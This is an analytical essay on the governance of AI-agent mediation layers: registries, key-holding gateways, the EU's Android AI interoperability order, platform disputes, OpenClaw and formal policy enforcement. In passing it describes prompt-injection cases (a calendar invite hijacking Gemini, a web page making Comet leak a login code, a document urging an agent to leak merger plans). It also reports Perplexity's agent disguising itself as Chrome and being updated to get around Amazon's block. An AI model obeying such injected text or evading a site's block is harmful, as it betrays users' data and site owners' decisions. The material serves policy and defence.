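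A refusal by the registry would also do limited harm at present, because agents can reach connectors in other ways. But a company that wants complete checking could reasonably block every connector outside the registry. Microsoft's criteria would then determine which tools the company's agents can use, so the power to refuse becomes more valuable as coverage improves.

Outsiders can inspect some of this. Researchers at Origin, a security company, found that Microsoft had published little about how the registry validates clients, manages consent and enforces access. Because the software runs on the user's computer, they were able to reverse-engineer it and found, among other things, the database that stores users' consent decisions. A customer of a gateway in the supplier's cloud would have to rely on the supplier's account of how it works. The containers are easier to examine because Microsoft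 has published their source code.

If a company sets its container rules through Intune and Entra, an attacker who can act as a sufficiently powerful administrator could probably loosen them on every computer. The flaw Mollema reported in 2025 would have let an attacker act as such an administrator.

Lock-in looks weakest at the container level. MXC works on Windows, macOS and Linux, and developers describe what they want in a common format that MXC translates for each system. As Origin points out, Microsoft released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it, and AI companies have their own sandboxes. Codex can use the protections built into macOS and Linux, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine. However, during the early preview, Microsoft warned of known problems in the policies that its software generated.

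The management products are harder to replace, because the agents' identities, rules and logs would be tied to them. A company may have relied on Entra and Intune for its staff for years, so agents would add only part of the difficulty of leaving. But that part is growing. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft extended its identity and governance controls for agents to more of its products and offered a standalone Azure AI Gateway, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

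### Why company gateways gather keys

Companies that build their own AI programs often put the check on a server instead of on each employee's computer. An important reason is to manage the secret keys that model suppliers give their customers. Anyone who has a customer's key can use the supplier's models at that customer's expense.

Suppose 15 teams each use models from four suppliers. If every team has its own key for each supplier, the company has 60 supplier keys spread across programs and settings files. With a gateway it needs only four, all on one server. Each team gets an internal key that works only at the gateway. The company can then limit a team's spending, move it to another model without changing its programs, or cut it off by cancelling its internal key. If a developer accidentally publishes an internal key, the company can replace it without contacting the suppliers.

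This improves security, but by less than it first appears. If each of the 60 keys independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the company has about a 45% chance of at least one leak and can expect 0.6 leaks on average. If the gateway also has a 1% chance of a break-in, the company will probably avoid one that year. But a break-in would expose as much access as all 60 keys together, so the expected loss is the same. The gateway reduces the expected loss only if its operators protect it better than an average team protects a key. They probably do, since it is their job, but the gateway is also a much more attractive target.

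Gateways that connect agents to tools may also hold keys to mailboxes and customer databases. A thief can use these keys to read the company's mail, a risk beyond the large bill that can result from a stolen model key.

### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software call models from many suppliers in a single format. Developers can use it as a library in their own programs or run it as a gateway. In early 2026, people and automated systems downloaded it about 95 million times a month.

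On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. They had stolen the project's real publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that they had compromised earlier. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy to look for known flaws. Because Trivy ran where it could reach the credentials, it was part of LiteLLM's security apparatus in the sense that Anderson's panel had described in 1972.

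The malicious code searched a computer for cloud credentials, passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attackers. One of the two releases ran whenever Python started, even to run a program unrelated to LiteLLM. An engineer noticed the attack after a bug in the code made a computer run out of memory. More careful attackers might have gone undetected for much longer.

Accounts of how long the releases were available range from less than an hour to more than five hours. At 95 million downloads a month, the average is about 130,000 an hour, so the difference could amount to several hundred thousand downloads. The number of malicious copies downloaded was probably much smaller, because many projects specify an older version and would not have received the new ones. LiteLLM's developers said that companies running the gateway from its official container image were unaffected for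 the same reason.

The March attack is therefore only limited evidence about gateways, because it hit a software package, LiteLLM, that many victims may have used only as a library. It also isn't an example of capture, since the attackers stole credentials and did not rewrite anyone's rules. It does show how attackers can reach a widely used layer through a supplier that its users have probably never considered. If a malicious release ran on a gateway, it could have collected the keys for every model supplier from that one machine.

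By June, flaws in the gateway itself had been disclosed. One, made public in April, was in the code that checks a caller's key. The gateway inserted whatever the caller sent into a database query, so someone without a valid key could send part of a query instead and read from the database where the gateway kept its credentials. They might also have been able to change the stored data, which is closer to controlling the rules than anything in the March attack. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw within days.

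An update closes such a hole but does not cancel keys that someone has already copied. A company that can't rule out a theft has to replace every key the gateway held. If it cancels a service's old key before the new one is in place, its agents can't use that service in the meantime.

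## 2025 to 2026: Disputes over whose AI assistants may act on a platform

A company can choose which gateway holds its keys, but a phone's owner mostly has to accept the layer that comes with the operating system. Google owns that layer on Android and also makes the AI assistant Gemini, so it controls how much competing assistants can do on most European phones. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give those assistants the same access as Gemini to many Android features.

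The order applies Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires a gatekeeper to let other firms use, free of charge, the operating system features that its own services use. The legal term is *interoperability*, the ability of one firm's product to use the functions of another's. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), this procedure only specifies how a gatekeeper must comply, so the result binds Google but carries no fine. The Commission did not find that Google had broken the law, but if Google ignores the measures, the Commission can open a separate case that does carry a fine.

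### What an assistant needs from a phone

Suppose a woman is cooking when she asks an assistant to text her sister tomorrow's flight number and order more milk. The phone first has to detect that she is talking to the assistant, a stage the Commission calls *invocation*. Many Android phones have a low-power chip that listens for a phrase such as "Hey Google" even while the screen is off. If an assistant can't use the chip, she has to dry her hands and open its app.

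The assistant then needs *context*, in this case the flight number in an email. Android has a central index, AppSearch, of data that apps have chosen to share. Only the phone's default assistant, often Gemini, could search it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, a legal analysis of the Commission's April draft.

The assistant can then send the text through *App Functions*, a part of Android that works much like the tool calls a company's agent makes. The developer of a messaging app lists tasks that other software may request, such as "send a message", and the details each task requires. The assistant picks a task from the list and supplies the sister's name and the text, and the messaging app sends the message. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) introduced early tools of this kind to Android developers in February and named Gemini as an assistant that would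 use them.

The supermarket's app may not offer any such tasks. For apps that don't, Android has *Computer Control*, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would, while the user does something else with the phone. It can work with apps whose developers have done nothing to prepare for it, but it is much harder to limit. Permission to send a message covers one kind of action, whereas software that can press any button in the supermarket's app can also change the delivery address.

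To do all this, the assistant needs resources such as memory and processor time, and it has to keep running in the background. It may also need a language model on the phone, which can work without an internet connection and keeps the email's contents off a remote server.

### Why the Commission intervened

About 60% of Europe's mobile users have Android devices. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of the important features are available almost exclusively to Gemini. For example, Google reserved Computer Control for its own services, so an assistant that people installed themselves could not use it.

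Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) replied for Google in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that Android already has a competitive market. Tens of millions of people a day use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on it, and phone makers can build other companies' assistants more deeply into their devices after vetting them. The first point is true of assistants that mainly answer questions, which don't need to operate other apps, but it is less relevant to assistants that do, for example to order milk.

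The second point depends on how free phone makers are to choose an assistant. Digital Watch's *Google stopped Motorola from using Perplexity as default assistant* reports a Perplexity executive's testimony at an American antitrust trial. He said that Motorola could install Perplexity's assistant on new phones, but that contracts with Google prevented it from making the assistant the default. He was not a neutral witness, but the judge in that case did ban exclusive distribution contracts for Gemini in September 2025.

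The Commission acted before Gemini had become the leading AI service on mobile devices, largely because it thought Gemini was uniquely placed to do so. Early action avoids the delay of an ordinary antitrust case, but the Commission had less evidence of harm than a court would usually have.

### The eleven features

The decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require a rival to get a certificate first.

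| Stage | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over the current app and use what is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to apps' data on the device | Search data that apps and the user have agreed to share | Google may require one |
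| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Google may require one |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Ask apps, including Gmail and Google Calendar, to do listed tasks | Google may require one |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window | Google may require one |
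| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Google may require one |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use the phone's existing models on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working when it is not on the screen | No |

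Google must provide these in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their wake phrases at the same time. The April draft had set 1 January 2027 for most features, so Gemini keeps its advantage seven months longer than the Commission first proposed.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis of the final decision, counts twelve features because it removes only proactive suggestions from the draft's thirteen. It still counts access to Google's own services, such as Gmail, as a separate feature. The Commission now includes that access under structured on-device integration, so its list is not missing a twelfth feature. The analysis also includes a table that says the Commission renamed this feature "features for access to resources", but that is the Commission's heading for the group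 that contains on-device models and background execution.

Assistants with equal rights may still perform unequally. The chip that listens for wake phrases has little memory, and the April draft let Google limit the number of assistants using it if the hardware could not support more. Programs that compete for the same processor also slow one another down by different amounts. If a rival assistant takes twice as long as Gemini to order milk, the cause might be Google's priorities, the phone or the rival's own code, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

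The final text makes this kind of checking harder. In several places the draft required Google to create or open an *API*, a documented set of commands that other programs can call. Anyone can call an API and compare the result with the documentation. The final text more often describes the ability a rival must have and lets Google decide how to provide it. That should remain applicable for longer as Android changes, but someone has to measure whether rivals get what Gemini gets. Google must also report on its progress, but under the final text most of those reports become public only if the Commission asks for a non-confidential version.

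### Who certifies Google's rivals

The certificate covers most of what makes an assistant useful as an agent. Without it, an assistant could hear the woman's request and run in the background, but might not be able to search her apps for the flight number, send the text through App Functions or operate the supermarket's app.

Google writes the conditions, but the Commission requires them to be objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and to concern privacy, security or the integrity of the device. Google may not add commercial requirements. According to Wolters Kluwer, the conditions can include having "advanced reasoning capabilities" and being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". A developer may also have to show that it keeps up with new vulnerabilities in AI systems.

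These phrases are open to interpretation. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether an assistant is adequately hardened against prompt injection, since no assistant resists it completely. Google could define the phrase by publishing a set of attacks and a pass mark, which a rival could prepare for, or it could leave the phrase vague and decide case by case.

Wolters Kluwer argues that the Commission has given back a kind of discretion that it denied to Apple. In March 2025, the Commission specified how Apple must let other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones, work with iPhones. It decided that a gatekeeper could not choose which third parties benefit from Article 6(7), and it rejected trust as a reason for refusal because trust is subjective and outsiders can't verify it. It also read the Act as allowing a gatekeeper to protect the integrity of its system, but not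 to restrict access for security or privacy, which lawmakers had considered as separate grounds and rejected. Google's certificate, by contrast, may take account of integrity, security and privacy.

The analysis plausibly explains this contrast by suggesting that the Commission may think AI agents are riskier than headphones. A bad pair of headphones might expose the text of some notifications. An assistant that can operate every app on a phone might send money or delete a year's email, and an instruction hidden in a web page could be enough to make it do so. That risk justifies a stricter test, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the owner of a competing assistant write the test.

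How much discretion Google gets depends on the procedure around the test. Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and consult third parties and the Commission on them, then publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May. A rival will have three months to object to a condition that only Gemini could easily meet. The rival can't veto the condition, but the Commission would see Google ignore the objection and could open a case against it.

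Each assessment must finish within four weeks, so an assistant submitted on the first day should have an answer by the end of May, about two months before the deadline for the features. The time limit prevents a reviewer from asking for more information until the product is out of date, but a reviewer could still refuse quickly on poor grounds.

Independent certifiers are the most important limit, and the two sides describe them differently. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that an outside body could give an assistant access to the restricted features without any oversight by Google or the phone makers. Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves these bodies, can revoke certificates, and appoints whoever hears appeals. Both can be right, because a certifier may be free to approve a particular assistant while still depending on Google for its place in the scheme. A certifier that expects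 to lose that place if it approves too many of Gemini's competitors isn't very independent, even if Google never reviews its decisions.

The appeals body looks like the weakest part of the design. Under the Android decision, a rival that Google has refused would take its complaint to a body that Google chooses. In the Epic case, by contrast, Judge Donato did not let Google alone choose who would consider disputes over security measures. The rival could still complain to the Commission or go to court, but either would probably take far longer than four weeks.

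According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, the measures also require Google to let users give restricted features to an app that hasn't qualified for a certificate. They regard this as a loophole, but it weakens the claim that no rival can match Gemini without a certificate. How much it helps rivals will depend on the screens and warnings users must get through. Google's own procedure for installing unregistered Android apps includes a restart and a day's wait, and few people would go through that to try a new assistant. The Commission has prohibited unnecessarily cumbersome settings, so Google and its rivals will probably argue over which delays are necessary.

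Wolters Kluwer is therefore right that the Commission has restored some of Google's discretion, but Google has much less than Apple has over apps in its own store. If the certifiers are independent in practice, Google's main power will be over the wording of the conditions.

FSFE's *DMA* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe's statement on the April draft, objected that Google could still make developers verify themselves through Google Play, open a Google account or sign its developer agreement before using the features. The final ban on commercial requirements should rule out some such conditions, but a free account with an identity check isn't obviously commercial, and requiring one would exclude the same volunteer developers who refuse to register their apps.

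### Suspension

Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause serious and immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the text doesn't say how strong the evidence must be, and that Google gathers and judges that evidence itself. Google's automatic systems for disabling harmful apps have wrongly flagged legitimate ones before.

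Some power to stop an assistant immediately is hard to avoid. If an assistant with a million users starts forwarding their private messages to a stranger, waiting four weeks for a certifier to act would be unreasonable. Like a kill switch, this power is less dangerous than a general power to change rules.

But a wrongful suspension would harm a competitor. If Google suspended a rival's assistant in the week the rival launched a new product, users could switch to Gemini, and some would stay there after Google lifted the suspension. As a safeguard, Google could send its evidence to the assistant's developer and an outside certifier on the same day, and the suspension could lapse unless the certifier agreed within a week or so. Another safeguard would be to hold Gemini to the same standard. The Apple decision required that measures protecting a system's integrity apply equally to the gatekeeper's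 own services, and Wolters Kluwer found that the April draft for Android kept that wording. Researchers have already found serious flaws in Gemini to which such a rule could apply.

### The security objections

In 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that a malicious calendar invitation could hijack Gemini and make it operate lights and shutters in a person's home. Criminals have also spent years abusing Android's accessibility services, which let software read the screen and press buttons for people who can't easily do so themselves. Malware usually tricks the phone's owner into granting it access to these services, and can then empty the owner's bank account.

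Good evidence supports two parts of Google's case. Outsiders can hijack assistants that have deep access to a phone, and asking for consent is a weak defence against a persuasive fraudster. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote Ashwini Rao, a security entrepreneur, who adds that people get tired of consent requests, especially when a task has many steps.

The same evidence doesn't show that a certified rival would be more dangerous than Gemini. It also doesn't show how much new danger the order creates, given that accessibility services already give malware something similar to screen automation. Nobody can measure that yet, because rivals won't have the features until 2027. Much of Kleidermacher and Liderman's post concerns fraud in general, and its fraud figures, including the estimate of scam losses that Google also used to defend its registration of Android developers, don't cover rival assistants.

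Google's best specific objection concerns ambient data, meaning live input from the microphone, camera and screen. This isn't among the five restricted features, so Google can't require a certificate for it. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that any unvetted app could get continuous, hidden access. "Hidden" seems too strong, since the European Commission requires the same conditions for consent and awareness that apply to Google's own services. But someone could agree once and forget about it. It's also strange that an assistant may need a certificate to search an email app's stored data, but not to watch the screen while the owner reads the email.

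Twelve outside experts signed the post's call for closer consultation with security specialists. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ and TrustCB. They know the subject well, and their employers might also get work from a certification scheme.

Apple (2026) raised similar concerns about the April draft in its consultation response, which covered accidental audio recording, access to data, actions in apps, and conflicts with the EU's cybersecurity rules. Apple is subject to Article 6(7) too and could face a similar order over Siri, so it had its own reasons to want a narrow reading. The April draft also lacked the certificate that the Commission later allowed.

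EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise before the final decision in which any assistant could have ordinary access to apps, but deep access to the system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. The Commission's decision also set two tiers, but it defined them differently and assigned Google to write the conditions.

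EPICENTER's version is better on who writes the rules, because the requirements would come from public law and not from a competitor. But the main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act were due to begin only in December 2027, four months after the Android deadline, and the Act lets the makers of most products assess themselves. Standards for AI agents are also at an early stage, and a general certificate for secure software might provide little evidence of whether an assistant will obey an instruction hidden in an email.

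### Support for the order, and Google's appeal

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics institute, supported the Android measures in a working paper it wrote before the final decision. Part of the case for them is speed, because the Digital Markets Act puts duties on gatekeepers directly, while an antitrust case against a single practice can take a decade to produce a remedy. The dispute between Epic and Apple over payment links illustrates the delay. After ten years with one assistant that has learned their habits and contacts, people may not switch when a court opens the phone to others.

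The Commission adopted the order in less than six months, which is a problem if it chose the wrong features or opened them too early. But Google has about a year to carry out the order, which leaves time to correct the certification terms before they affect most users.

Google appealed on 29 September 2026. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* names the court as the EU General Court in Luxembourg. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data, open Android to* quotes Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, as saying "We're appealing decisions that will force us to share people's private search history". That remark, like most of his statement, was about a second order of 16 July, on search data. On Android, he said the Commission would weaken vital security protections. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision,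 so Google has to keep preparing for February's draft terms unless the court grants it a pause. Sood (2026) writes in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* that the changes could eventually let people choose ChatGPT as their preferred assistant and start it by voice.

### Meta and the chatbots on WhatsApp

On Android, the owner of the operating system decides what an assistant can do in other companies' apps. A single service can also shut assistants out, as Meta did on WhatsApp. Companies use WhatsApp's business interface to exchange messages with customers, and AI firms had used it to let people chat with assistants such as ChatGPT. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude firms whose main product on the interface was an AI assistant, though an airline, for example, could still use a chatbot to answer passengers' questions. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot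 left WhatsApp when the ban took effect for existing services in January 2026, while Meta's own assistant stayed.

Meta said that the interface was meant for businesses serving their customers and that the chatbots strained its systems. After the Commission objected, Meta offered to readmit them for a fee, reported at the time to be roughly 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country. A user who received ten replies a day would then cost an AI company €15 to €39 a month, as much as many paid subscriptions and far too much for a free service. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said competitors could not sustain the fee.

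On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates the company. The order is an interim measure under ordinary antitrust law, not the Digital Markets Act. Meta was given five working days to comply, and the Commission had last used this power in 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

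Meta announced an appeal and accused the Commission of making European businesses subsidise OpenAI and other very large companies. The complaint has some merit, since a popular assistant sends far more messages than an airline's help desk and the servers cost money. But the order only restores the earlier conditions, under which such replies were free. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that the chatbots didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

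Meta first refused the chatbots access to WhatsApp and then set a high price for it, so the dispute had little to do with mediation. Meta excluded them as a class rather than offering to check what they did and block harmful messages. The assistants could only reply to people who wrote to them and couldn't operate anything on WhatsApp, which made the remedy much simpler than the Android one. Meta needed days to restore its old terms, whereas Google has to build new functions and a system for deciding who may use them.

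### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is more directly about agents, because Perplexity's software acts inside a customer's account. The assistant in its Comet browser can search Amazon, compare products and place an order while the customer is logged in. Amazon sued in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar state law.

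Amazon said it had repeatedly told Perplexity to stop. It alleged that Comet's agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day to get around the block. Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and respect a shop's decision on whether to allow them. It also said Comet put customers' data at risk. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, had shown that summer that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet reveal a user's email address and a one-time login code.

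Perplexity answered that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer, an idea that also underlies proposals for user-controlled agents. It argued that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep looking at advertisements. Amazon does have an interest in the outcome, since it sells a lot of advertising and has its own shopping assistant. Amazon had also released Buy for Me, a feature that places orders on other shops' websites, and some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

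On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's Comet agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon would probably succeed, because the agent had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 about Power Ventures, which logged in to Facebook for its users after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit temporarily suspended the injunction the following week. The injunction and its suspension were pre-trial rulings that didn't finally decide whether Perplexity had broken the law.

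In the Register of Copyrights' view, valid credentials probably protect a user from liability under section 1201. But under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, they may not be enough once the website's owner has objected. Perplexity could therefore lose under that Act while a banned AI researcher might win under section 1201, even though both logged in with a working password.

Amazon, too, refused access rather than letting Comet's agent in and judging each purchase. But its demand that agents identify themselves could lead to mediation, because a shop that can recognise an agent can also let it compare prices but not buy, or limit how much it spends. Honest identification would help prevent fraud but also make it easier to exclude a competitor, so customers who want both protection and a choice of agent have reason to care who decides which agents get in.

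The Android order doesn't settle that question for a European shopper. For App Functions, both the user and the app maker have to agree before an assistant can act. For Computer Control, the European Commission's summary mentions the user's consent but not the app maker's, so a rival assistant might open a supermarket's app without the supermarket's agreement. The supermarket could still try to detect and block an assistant that had Google's certificate and the user's consent, and Google would have no duty to prevent this.

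## Proposals for dividing control over what agents may do

The Commission's Android order lets Google write the conditions for rival assistants and doesn't oblige any shop to serve them. Since 2025, researchers, developers and lawyers have proposed ways to spread this kind of power. Some proposals call for agents that answer only to their users, or rules that a company can take to another supplier. Others would share decisions among several parties, or put legal duties on whoever writes the rules. Most of these proposals address capture and lock-in. They do less about outages, which shared decisions could make more common.

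### Agents that answer only to their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish agents by whom they serve. A *platform agent* belongs to a company that runs, or hopes to run, a large online service, and acts in that company's interests. An *agent advocate* represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client, and runs on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

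They expect platform agents to dominate by default, because the big platforms already have the users, data and money. A platform's agent that shops, books travel and reads the news for someone could favour the platform's products without the user noticing. An Airbnb guest can now arrange a second visit directly with the host, but would have fewer chances to do so if a platform's agent handled all such arrangements. After several years, the user would also find it hard to switch to an agent that knew nothing about them.

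One of Kapoor and colleagues' three demands is that governments provide computing power and capable AI models that no platform owns, because a company that supplies the model behind an advocate can change its terms. Open models don't remove this dependence on suppliers, since the best ones now come mainly from Chinese companies, which have to follow their government's rules.

They also call for open standards for interoperability and safety. Each agent would carry a *credential* that describes its abilities and links its actions to a person or company who can answer for them. Deals between agents would go through *clearinghouses*, independent servers that check them for fraud, collusion and prompt injection.

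Their third demand is for regulation that stops platforms from shutting competitors out, for example by blocking agents from the screens that people use. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) also argues that people should have a legal right to reach their own data and the systems they depend on with whatever software they choose. Boulos points out that Amazon blocks ChatGPT, and that Salesforce, which owns Slack, changed its terms to stop the AI search tool Glean from using Slack data. He is head of policy at Imbue, which builds agent tools, so he has an interest in the outcome. The ACCESS Act, a narrower proposal in the US Congress, would make large platforms provide interfaces through which people's agents could review, and perhaps remove, the data those platforms hold about them.

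An access right would reduce capture and lock-in, but a shop could no longer keep out badly secured agents by refusing all agents. Kapoor and colleagues would limit any right to use a platform's programming interfaces to "appropriately authorized" agents, so someone would still have to decide which agents qualify.

The clearinghouses raise the same problem, because a server that every deal must pass through is a mediation layer. Each would do only one job, so Kapoor and colleagues don't expect them to become new platforms, but a clearinghouse can still break down, and whoever sets its entry conditions can still favour some agents over others. Several competing clearinghouses would reduce both dangers, provided agents could use any of them.

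Kapoor and colleagues also admit that platform agents will probably be more convenient and that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. They add that a company that builds an advocate might later turn it into a platform agent, and that most earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. They still call advocates with suitable safeguards a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that helps someone and harms nobody. That is too strong, since the platforms would lose revenue. Their paper reports no experiment, so the evidence has to come from agents that people already run for themselves.

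### OpenClaw

The best-known of these agents is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. Its central program, the Gateway, runs on the user's device. It connects to services such as email and calendars, and stores the user's preferences and the agent's memories in files that people can read and edit.

FitzGerald (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that an OpenClaw user can switch from Claude to ChatGPT or to an open model with a one-line command and keep all of this. If a model supplier has an outage or doubles its price, the user can move the same day. This is good evidence that an agent's designers choose whether to lock users in to one model. FitzGerald wants regulators to hold the leading agents to a similar standard, starting with a right to export memories and chat histories in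 a standard, readable format.

OpenClaw's security record is much less encouraging. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, it received 1,309 security reports. Its maintainers rejected 746 as invalid and published 535, nearly five a day. Reports of critical flaws were the least reliable, and the maintainers rejected 95 of those 109. These numbers partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws, and a closed product might have as many that nobody outside the company has found. But people who run OpenClaw at home have to install each fix themselves, whereas a platform could fix its own agent for everyone.

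Attackers can also get in through OpenClaw's add-ons, called *skills*. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that two skills stole data from Macs.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had copied existing skills for AI agents and later added code to steal credentials. A user who carefully inspected such a skill when installing it would have found nothing wrong. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

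OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per agent. Anyone else who can give the agent instructions shares its access to tools, so a company has to set up separate agents and credentials for people who shouldn't share that access. According to *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), IT departments in most organisations ban such agents by default. In September the project announced a supplier-neutral control plane to persuade them to allow the agents, but it hasn't reached version 1.0. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind behind its own control services and sandbox. Organisations that adopt user-controlled agents therefore tend to restore a central layer, though they can choose who runs it.

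ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, none of them critical, and that the project fixed all those it could act on. One lesson was that an agent must lose a permission as soon as someone withdraws it, even in the middle of a long task.

OpenAI, which sells a competing assistant, paid for some of this progress. Steinberger joined the company in February 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that it gives the OpenClaw Foundation money and technical help. These ties could eventually give OpenAI control of the project. But version 2.0 had 933 contributors, according to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), and anyone can build on the code, as Nvidia has done. If OpenAI used its influence against users, other developers could continue without it, provided they could keep up with security fixes.

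### Rules that can move to another supplier

A company could reduce lock-in by writing its rules in an open, precisely defined language, so that another supplier's software could apply them. This could also shorten an outage if the company kept a second supplier ready.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, wrote such rules in Datalog, an established language for deriving new facts from known ones. In plain words, one of their rules is:

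*Refuse an email if it goes to an outsider, untrusted material influenced it, and it carries confidential information.*

Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document, which the system labels untrusted, and then an internal file, which the system labels sensitive. FORGE, the enforcement software, records each event and the earlier events it may depend on. Labels pass along these connections, so anything the agent writes after reading both documents carries both labels. If the agent then tries to email an outsider, all three conditions hold (untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside recipient), and FORGE blocks the message.

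Palumbo and colleagues first tested this with a malicious document that told an agent to send out secret merger plans. With only a written warning in its instructions, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the formal rules, it never sent them and still completed the harmless task every time. Five trials is a small sample, but on AgentDojo, a larger benchmark, adding FORGE's rules to a simpler defence also cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

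The rules also stopped useful work. Without an attack, the agents completed 62.5% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 83.7%, or about a quarter fewer. This is probably in part because FORGE treats everything in the model's conversation history as a possible influence, so one untrusted page can taint a later, unrelated email. But on simulated airline customer service, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, perhaps because FORGE explained its refusals, so the agents could correct their mistakes. Each ruling in the airline test typically took less than a millisecond. In the merger-plan experiment, whole tasks took 35% to 104% longer, partly because agents kept working after a refusal.

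These experiments tested enforcement but not a change of supplier. Changing suppliers would be harder than copying a file of rules, because a rule that names the tool "send_email" doesn't apply if the new supplier calls the same tool "create_message". In FORGE's version of Datalog, anything the system can't derive counts as false, so the rule would not produce a refusal. If the new system allows whatever no rule forbids, the confidential email would be sent without an error message.

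Identities and logs cause similar trouble. "Finance manager" has to refer to the same people in both systems. A rule that requires an earlier approval will block everything if the new supplier starts with an empty history, and a rule about untrusted material will miss documents that the old system labelled as untrusted. A company could find many of these problems by replaying old requests through the new system and comparing the decisions, but only if it can export the old log.

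A portable rule can also be wrong. A language model can translate ordinary English into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation may omit or distort a condition. They recommend checking that the rules cover every requirement and that each rule is based on one.

### Four parties and one email

Several parties may have a good reason to restrict the same agent. Suppose a warehouse employee has her own agent, connected to her work email. She asks it to send a labour inspector a list of her colleagues' working hours, because she thinks the company is breaking the law. The agent's owner, her employer, the email platform and the state each have a rule that applies:

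- The employee, who owns the agent, permits it to send email to anyone.
- Her employer refuses to let staff records leave the company.
- The platform holds an agent's first message to a new address until a person confirms it.
- The state requires everyone to let reports to its inspectors through.

If a malicious web page hijacks the agent and makes it email the same list to a criminal, the first three rules give the same answers as before, and the state has no rule about the criminal's address. How the layer combines the answers determines what happens to the two emails.

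| Method | Report to the inspector | Email to the criminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any party may refuse | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any party may permit | Sent | Sent |
| The owner's answer comes first | Sent | Sent |
| The state's answer comes first, then the employer's, the platform's and the owner's | Sent | Blocked |

Letting any party refuse an action protects the colleagues from the criminal, but it also lets the employer block a report about itself. FORGE uses this rule and, like OASIS, calls it deny-overrides. Giving the owner's decision priority, as Schoen's owner override did for attestation, removes both the employer's veto and the colleagues' protection.

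Putting the state first gives the right result for both emails, but only because this state wrote a good rule. Another government could use that position to block every message to foreign journalists, and no other party could overrule it. A safer version would let the state's rule override a refusal only for messages to a short, published list of inspectors, without giving the state a general power to refuse. The list would need protection, because an attacker who added an address to it could get around the employer's rule.

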